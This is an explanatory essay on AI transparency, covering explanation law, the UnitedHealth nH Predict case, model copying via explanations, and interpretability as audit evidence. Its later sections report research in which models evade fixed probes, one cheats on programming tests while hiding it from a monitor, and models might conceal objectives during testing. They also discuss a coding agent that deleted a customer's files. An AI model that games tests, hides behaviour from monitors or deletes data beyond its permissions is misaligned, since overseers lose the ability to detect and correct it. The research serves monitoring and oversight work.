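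Some American states, including Illinois and California, have begun to legislate on AI audits and auditors. The strength of such a law depends on whether it makes audits compulsory, who may carry them out, and whether anyone outside the company gets the results. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but it doesn't require an audit. Fines run up to $1 million per violation.

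### Regulators and insiders

A regulator can demand information without a company's consent. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a data protection authority can order the bank to hand over any information it needs for an investigation. For the most serious breaches, it can fine the bank up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself.

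These are strong powers, but officials have to know where to use them. An authority with 50 investigators can't examine every bank's model, and its investigators couldn't learn from the applicant's refusal letter that this bank's model is worse than the others. An employee of the bank might be able to tell them.

Companies have sometimes made it expensive for employees to speak out. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report. California's 2025 law protects employees of frontier developers who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Other employees would have to rely on more general protections for people who report lawbreaking.

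A whistleblower can reveal a document that the company would never have given to an auditor. But she sees only part of the company and may misunderstand what she sees. Whistleblowers also often risk their careers, so it would be unwise to count on one coming forward.

### What can a refused applicant demand?

If the bank is in the EU and its decision is fully automated, the applicant has a right under Article 15 of the GDPR to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about what this phrase requires. The EU's Court of Justice answered much of this question in February 2025, in a case about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

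A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated the customer as a poor credit risk. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise, easily understood explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to their data. A complex formula isn't enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step in the calculation.

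The Court suggested that a company could explain how far a change in the customer's data would have led to a different result. This is very close to a counterfactual explanation, such as telling a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan if her debt had been the same as a typical borrower's.

Dun & Bradstreet also argued that its method was a trade secret. Under the ruling, a company that makes this argument must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. This is a sensible compromise because someone outside the company checks whether the information really is a trade secret.

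The bank might try to escape these duties by having an officer click "confirm" on every refusal, so that the decision was no longer fully automated. The Court made this harder in an earlier case, in 2023, about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. When the rules on automated decisions apply, the applicant can usually also give her side, contest the decision and ask for a human to review it.

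Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions in which a human plays a larger part. It lets a person demand a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of a decision when an organisation based that decision on the output of a high-risk system, such as one used for credit assessment. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article doesn't apply where other EU law already gives her the same right.

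She may have to wait for it. The AI Omnibus postponed the main duties for credit assessment systems to December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from those duties, but it depends on the same list of high-risk systems. The bank could well argue that Article 86 does not apply to it yet.

Neither law entitles her to the loan, but they give her a chance to find a mistake and a better basis for an appeal. Harlow, the customer whose files the coding agent deleted, can't use either right, because the agent made no decision about a person. Harlow's best protection would have been a clause in its contract with the software firm entitling it to the full trace after any data loss.

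### What a court made UnitedHealth disclose

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, covered about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. In November 2023, his estate and another family sued the insurer.

They allege that the company used a program called nH Predict to deny care that it had promised to cover. The program compares a patient with about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of American insurers. The company denies using the program to make coverage decisions, as the trade publication Becker's reports in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery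 in AI coverage denial case*.

The lawsuit alleges that about 90% of appeals against these denials succeeded, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Many people online have cited the 90% figure as nH Predict's error rate. Out of 100,000 denials, there would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Patients with a strong case are probably more likely to appeal, so we can't assume that 90% of the other 99,800 denials were also wrong. But if even 5% of them were, about 5,000 people would have lost care they were entitled to, and none of them would appear in the appeal statistics.

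In 2025 a federal judge let the families' lawsuit against UnitedHealth proceed for breach of contract because the company's plan documents stated that clinical staff and physicians would make claim decisions. The case therefore depends on whether a program made those decisions instead, and the families don't need to prove that the program's estimates are inaccurate.

UnitedHealth asked the court to start with the narrow issue of whether it had used nH Predict in place of doctors for the named patients. The judge refused. Then, in March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required the company to hand over:

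- documents about how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors' judgement;
- the names of the people who developed and approved it;
- the records and membership of UnitedHealth's internal AI Review Board, where they concern the program;
- any savings that the company expected on this kind of care when it bought naviHealth, the program's developer;
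- performance, pay and disciplinary records for the staff who recommend how much care patients get.

UnitedHealth did not have to hand over the program's data, rules or source code, or the medical guidelines behind it, because the court didn't think they were relevant to the contract claims. The staff records might still show whether managers expected staff to obey the program, which the source code couldn't. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, internal documents already show that naviHealth set a target in 2023 to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If that is right, a human could have signed every denial without much freedom to decide otherwise.

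The court's power had limits. It agreed that documents about care settings where naviHealth doesn't use the program were irrelevant, and it rejected a request for internal investigations into UnitedHealth's other algorithms. A plaintiff has to show that a document is relevant to her claim before she can get it, which is hard if she doesn't know what the company has.

The case has also been slow. Hilton reports in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29* that the company got an extra month to produce tens of thousands of documents. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (May 2026) gave the families until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a wider class of patients, and scheduled the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, more than four years after it began.

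Even that date may slip. The families want compensation for losses including the higher premiums they say members paid for a service they didn't get. In August, UnitedHealth asked to add a new defence based on the doctrine that customers generally can't use a lawsuit to challenge prices filed with a regulator. The families objected in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the company was more than a year late. The judge allowed the defence on 1 September, and the court told both sides in its *Scheduling Order* (2026) to propose new deadlines. As of October, no court had decided whether UnitedHealth broke its promise.

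Much of what the families have received may never become public without a trial. A settlement could compensate the families but leave other patients knowing little more about nH Predict than before.

### Is being able to see enough?

Ananny and Crawford criticised the habit of equating seeing a system with understanding it. They listed ten limits of transparency as an ideal, several of which concern power. Disclosure achieves little if the people who receive it can't make the company change. It can even help the company, which may bury an important fact among thousands of pages or claim that customers who could have read the details accepted the risk. A snapshot of a system that changes every week also goes out of date quickly. They would prefer people to look at how software, staff and institutions work together rather than examine one component.

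The record of published disclosures supports them. Developers have released long system cards for years, and outsiders still can't repeat many of the tests.

Even people with a formal power to act may not use it. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that private Medicare plans in the United States denied 3.2 million requests for care in 2023. Patients appealed only about 12% of the denials, though more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. A clearer denial letter might have persuaded a few more patients to appeal. But a sick 91-year-old may lack the strength or time to fight an insurer, however well he understands the reasons for the denial.

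This argument is strong against disclosure that stops at publication but weaker against transparency in general, because people with power also need information. The judge in Minnesota could order UnitedHealth to produce the AI Review Board's records, but she couldn't have decided what to do about nH Predict without evidence of how the company used it. Regulators are in the same position. The reasonable reply to Ananny and Crawford is to send information to people who can act on it and to require some of them to examine it.

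For the insurer, that could mean an outside body that reviews a random sample of denials, whether or not patients appeal. If it examined 1,000 and found 100 were wrong, the regulator could estimate the error rate across all denials to within about two percentage points and order the insurer to reopen the others. An outside body could review the bank's refusals in the same way, and applicants would not have to understand the model or even suspect a mistake.

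## What does each route cost, and which suits which purpose?

An outside body that reviews a bank's loan refusals needs investigators, access to the bank's files and the power to make the bank respond. A loan officer can read a five-parameter formula without any of these, but such a formula could not run a coding agent. The table compares the five routes on six criteria. Asterisks mark entries where researchers disagree or the evidence conflicts.

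| | Intrinsic | Post-hoc | Mechanistic | Operational | Social |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effect on capability | Often small on tabular data*, large for sparse language models | None | None, unless developers train on the findings | None on the model, but approvals slow the work | None directly, but reviews can delay a release |
| Faithfulness | Complete for a small model, partial for Steerling-8B* | Exact for a counterfactual, doubtful for LIME* | Testable by intervention, but sensitive to the analyst's choices* | High for actions, none for reasons | Depends on what outsiders can demand |
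| Reach to frontier models | None so far | Yes, by rerunning the model | Some behaviours, not whole models* | Yes | Yes |
| Expertise needed | Little to read, a lot to build | Little to run, more to interpret | Specialists | Ordinary engineering | Legal and technical |
| Running cost | Almost none for a loan formula, 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute for a sparse language model | Seconds to minutes per explanation | High: an NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation | Storage, plus heavy costs after an incident | High and slow: years for a lawsuit |
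| Who can check the result | Anyone who has the model | Anyone who can query the model | Anyone with the weights, often only the developer | Anyone with an independent copy of the log | Courts, regulators, sometimes the public |

The table leaves out a language model's written reasoning, which is cheap to collect but doesn't fit any one column.

*Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) draws a sharper contrast between post-hoc and mechanistic methods. It describes post-hoc methods as needing few resources and scaling easily but liable to mislead, and mechanistic methods as needing many resources but closer to what the model computes. The paper is right about resources but overstates the difference in faithfulness, since a post-hoc counterfactual makes an exact claim about the model, while a mechanistic finding can change with the analyst's settings.

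*AI Transparency in Practice* (Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky, 2023) found that people who build AI systems also have little confidence in post-hoc tools. The study surveyed 52 builders who work on transparency and interviewed seven more, but only 19 of the 52 finished the survey, so the finding is tentative. The study recommends a readable model wherever people must be able to trace a decision.

### What could a rival or a thief learn from an explanation?

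A rival can copy the bank's model without seeing its parameters, by sending it applications and training a second model on the answers. Explanations may make this easier. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that exploit explanations, cites an experiment with counterfactuals in which the copy agreed with the original on about 93% of cases after 1,000 queries. Offering several different counterfactuals made copying even more effective. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving applicants several, so serving applicants fully also helps a rival copy the model.

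Other explanations seem to give away less. In *CUTPURSE*, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested LIME and SHAP on six tabular datasets and five types of model. Knowing which variables mattered most gave a copier no consistent advantage. Some other numbers in LIME's output did help, but withholding them offered little protection because a copier could work out equally useful ones from their own data. Magara and colleagues tested only the default settings and don't claim that explanations are harmless in general.

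Someone copying the bank's model needs hundreds or thousands of answers from it, while the refused applicant needs only a few about her own case. So the bank can explain her refusal in full and still limit how many explanations anyone can request automatically.

Explanations can also leak personal data. Magara and colleagues cite a finding by Shokri and colleagues that explanations can make it easier to tell whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If a lender had trained a model only on people who had gone bankrupt, learning that someone's record was in the data would reveal their bankruptcy. Adrian Weller, a machine-learning researcher at Cambridge, notes in *Transparency* (2017) that the same person can want both privacy for her own data and an explanation of the system that uses it.

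Companies more often object that disclosure would expose trade secrets. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that courts and regulators should make companies defend this claim. They say secrecy benefits society only if disclosure would let competitors copy an innovation for free and so stop the innovator from recovering its investment. A public agency that commissions a custom system has already paid for the development, so its supplier has little need for secrecy. The bank has a better case for secrecy because it competes with other lenders.

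Even then, Cofone and Strandburg want different disclosures for different audiences, such as error rates for everyone and code for regulators only. Suppose the bank published that its model wrongly refuses 10% of the men who would have repaid and 20% of the women. Those figures wouldn't help a competitor copy the model or an applicant raise her score. But under their proposal, the bank would have to justify the gap or disclose more.

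I think this is the most useful idea in the dispute over secrecy, but it is harder to apply to loans than it sounds, because the bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. To measure wrongful refusals properly, it would have to lend to a random sample of applicants it would normally turn down.

 

### When does disclosure lead to gaming?

Banks also argue that applicants who know the rules will manipulate them. Cofone and Strandburg, who first made this argument in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019), think this happens much less often than companies suggest. A disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming only if all four of these conditions hold:

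1. The score is a loose enough stand-in for what the bank cares about to leave room for manipulation.
2. The disclosure concerns something that applicants can change.
3. Changing it costs them less than they gain.
4. The change raises their score without making them more likely to repay.

Lipton's borrower, who requests higher credit limits and spends the same amount, meets all four conditions. An applicant can't change her age, so disclosing how much the model weighs it fails the second condition. Paying off debt fails the fourth, because it probably does make her more likely to repay. The bank could therefore explain most of its model and withhold only how it uses credit limits, or stop using them. Secrecy is easier to defend for a fraud detector, because criminals can change their methods with little effort and have a lot to gain.

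Weller makes a more general point, that true information can leave everyone worse off even if nobody cheats. His example is Braess's paradox, a result about road traffic, and Weller's *Challenges for Transparency* (2017) gives the figures. Six cars can take either of two routes. Each route has a narrow road, where the delay is ten times the number of cars, and a wide road, where it is 50 plus the number of cars. With three cars on each route, every driver's delay is

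$$10 \times 3 + (50 + 3) = 83$$

Then all the drivers learn of a shortcut that links the two narrow roads and avoids both wide ones. Its delay is ten plus the number of cars on it. Drivers switch to the shortcut until it no longer saves them time, which leaves two cars on each of the three routes and four on each narrow road. A driver on one of the old routes now has a delay of

$$10 \times 4 + (50 + 2) = 92$$

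A driver who takes the shortcut also has a delay of 40 + 12 + 40 = 92. Everyone is slower than before, and nobody can do better by switching routes alone. The example proves that this can happen, but not that it is common. The same kind of thing could happen in lending if so many borrowers raised their credit limits that the bank had to charge everyone more.

A company may also explain a decision only to keep a customer content, so Weller distinguishes an explanation's audience from its beneficiary. He cites an experiment in which researchers asked to jump the queue for a photocopier. People agreed 60% of the time when the researcher gave no reason, 94% when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% when the reason was empty ("because I have to make copies"). But in the original 1978 study, an empty reason worked no better than giving none when the researcher wanted 20 copies instead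 of five. An empty reason may likewise fail to satisfy an applicant who badly needs a loan.

### What happens when developers train on a transparency signal?

If a probe detects dishonesty in a model's activations, a developer might train the model to lower the probe's score. Training can lower the score by making the model more honest, or by changing how it represents dishonesty so that the probe no longer detects it. In the second case, the developer has lost a detector and may believe that the problem is gone. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good measure once people make it a target.

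*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares two ways of training small open models against probes. When the researchers kept the probes fixed, the models soon evaded them and remained quite harmful. When they updated the probes after every training step, the models became much less harmful and, in a separate experiment, more honest. New probes could still detect harmfulness and dishonesty in the activations afterwards.

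The models often improved by reinterpreting harmful requests rather than refusing them, which a developer might not expect. In one case, a model answered a question about bombs with a recipe for chicken fajitas. It is also unclear whether updating the probes would keep working on a frontier model, which might evade them in ways a small model can't.

A chain of thought raises the same problem, which is why OpenAI tries to keep its graders away from it. But developers may be able to train for clearer reasoning without rewarding the model for hiding anything. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward reasoning that helps to predict what the model does next. For each prompt *x*, the model produces *n* pairs of reasoning *z* and output *o*, and pair *i* earns

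$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log \pi(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \pi(o_i \mid x, z_k)\right]$$

where π is the probability that the model assigns to the output, and |*o<sub>i</sub>*| is the output's length. Suppose the coding agent proposes to delete folder A, which has a probability of 0.8 after the agent's own reasoning, and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after three other samples of reasoning. The average is 0.3, so the bracket equals log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If the probability were 0.8 after all four, the reward would be zero, because the reasoning would have told a reader nothing that the prompt didn't.

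This reward doesn't involve a monitor or a list of bad behaviours, so the model can't earn it by learning what a particular monitor looks for. To discourage the model from earning it by inventing a private code, Anwar and colleagues also penalise the model when the same reasoning starts to lead to different outputs.

They tried the method on a small model that had learned to cheat on programming tests and hide it from a monitor:

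| Model | Solutions that cheat | Cheats the monitor catches | Other solutions it wrongly flags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the new training | 86.3% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward only | 10.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Reward and penalty | 26.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

The version with the penalty is more useful because its monitor raises few false alarms, but the monitor still misses more than 60% of the cheats. In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues started with a larger model that had learned to write shorter reasoning. Their training then recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on one set of science questions while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. A language model rated the monitorability, and people might have rated it differently.

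A signal is most likely to lose its meaning when a developer penalises the model for revealing bad behaviour, since the easiest way to avoid the penalty is to stop revealing it. Rewarding a label can fail too. Steerling-8B's training made concepts match their labels without ensuring that the concepts drove the output. Training for legibility is easier to defend if the developer rewards clarity, whatever the reasoning contains, and keeps a separate test that never affects training. The developer also shouldn't use that test to choose which version to release, because training ten versions and picking the one with the fewest flags also selects for models that avoid flags, though much less strongly than training on them would.

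A generalised additive model avoids the problem because its form forces every prediction to be the sum of its curves, whatever the training rewards.

### How do the routes depend on one another?

An auditor can't establish what the coding agent did last March unless somebody kept the trace. Engineers need the same trace to rerun the agent or recompute its activations. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) predicts that companies will comply with the law on agents mainly by reconstructing inputs, tool calls, approvals and outcomes, rather than by presenting the chain of thought as an explanation. That seems right, because current methods are far from giving a full mechanistic account of a long agent run.

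But the trace doesn't show what the firm should fix. If the agent deleted Harlow's folder because of the phrase "old data", the firm could change its instructions. If the agent would have deleted the folder whatever the engineer had written, the firm needs a different model or tighter permissions. The firm could distinguish these cases only by rerunning the agent or studying the model's internals.

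Even a correct finding may have no effect if no one has to act on it. Suppose a researcher at the software firm discovers an internal pattern that precedes wrong deletions. A busy manager can ignore it if the firm has no release gate and no customer or regulator can demand an answer.

### Could mechanistic findings serve as audit evidence?

Sengupta and colleagues propose that auditors, certifiers and insurers rely on mechanistic findings. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) develop the argument for this in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, which reviews 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks and concludes that governments increasingly want evidence that a model has no hidden objectives. Behavioural tests can show that a model is biased or has a dangerous ability, but they can't provide this evidence, because a model that conceals an objective during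 testing produces the same test results as a model without one.

Seth and Sankarapu want the law to limit reliance on behavioural tests. Outside evaluators already test frontier models before release, and Seth and Sankarapu would also let them use linear probes, activation patching and comparisons of the model before and after training. They cite a study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If one response in 1,000 were deceptive, the probes would produce at most 99 correct flags and about 999 false ones in 100,000 responses, so an auditor would still have to investigate each flag by other means.

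The evaluators would need deeper access to the models than they usually get. Their findings would also have to be reproducible, and *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) gives reason to doubt that they would be. Mahale studied how GPT-2 small, an old and tiny language model, predicts the recipient in a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". He searched for the circuit responsible using thousands of combinations of settings from published software, then turned each result into the kind of statement a company might file under the AI Act.

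To measure disagreement, Mahale calculated the chance that two randomly chosen combinations lead to different statements:

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Here *N* is the number of combinations, and *n<sub>c</sub>* is the number that lead to statement *c*. If five of ten analysts credited the model's early layers, three credited its late layers and two credited its middle layers, *F* would be 1 − 28/90, or about 69%.

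Mahale found 73.2% disagreement. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the combinations of settings, credited a large circuit mainly in the early layers. The next most common, from 28.5%, credited a small circuit mainly in the late layers. When he fixed the most influential setting, the measure used to evaluate circuits, the disagreement fell only to 59.4%. He proposes that a company file such a statement only if at least 80% of defensible analyses agree on it.

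The figure may exaggerate how often real auditors would disagree, since they would probably choose similar settings. It also comes from one small model and one task, and more than half of the combinations produced no statement at all. The circuits weren't arbitrary, since statements based on them disagreed less often than statements based on random circuits of the same size (27% of pairs, compared with 42%). But a company could try many settings and file the most flattering result, which is a good reason to settle the method before anyone sees the results.

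An auditor who relies on mechanistic findings should therefore agree on the settings in advance and have a second team repeat the analysis. She should also report how often the method finds planted problems, because a clean result is weak evidence without that figure. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) adds that reviewers must be able to check whether the evidence is relevant. It also tests whether audit reports written by language models rely on internal evidence from the wrong case.

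No accepted standard covers all this. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes that researchers develop guidelines by reviewing and refining findings after publication. It acknowledges that nobody has settled who would govern the guidelines, and that exhaustive tests of frontier models could take too much computation. For now, mechanistic findings can help an auditor decide where to look and can support a claim that a problem exists, but they shouldn't be the main evidence that a model is safe.

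### What does each person need in the two cases?

These are the main needs in each case, with the best source available today:

| Who | Refused loan | Deleted files |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Affected person | Why the bank refused her and what would change the decision: a readable model or a counterfactual | The files, an account of what happened, and payment: a backup, the trace, and a contract or lawsuit |
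| Engineer | Whether the model relies on bad data or a false pattern: readable curves, or LIME and SHAP as leads | What led the agent to choose the folder: the trace, then reruns on a copy of the server, with probes and features as leads |
| Auditor | How the model treats comparable applicants and how often it is wrong: queries, repayment records and version history | Whether the controls worked and how often the agent makes this mistake: approval records and repeated trials, if the firm gives access |
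| Regulator | Whether the bank's refusals break the law: legal powers to demand its records, and an outside review of a sample | Whether other firms' agents cause similar losses: very little, because firms seldom have to report them |

The bank can meet most of these needs now. It should use a readable model if one is about as accurate as the alternatives, because the applicant, the engineer and the auditor can then all work from the same calculation. Otherwise, it can compute counterfactuals and test them on the model. The hardest figure to get is the rate of wrongful refusals, and a more readable model wouldn't provide it.

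The software firm is in a weaker position. Even with the trace and the reruns, nobody can fully explain to Harlow why the model chose the folder. If the folder held personal data about people in the EU, the GDPR may require Harlow to report the loss to a data protection authority within 72 hours, and Harlow would need the firm's help to do so.

Weller warns that people can spend so much effort on understanding a system that they neglect the safety they wanted from it. The software firm could easily make this mistake. It should begin with backups and a rule that a person must approve any deletion of customer data, then send copies of its logs to somebody outside the firm. These measures use ordinary software and would have helped Harlow more than a study of the agent's activations.
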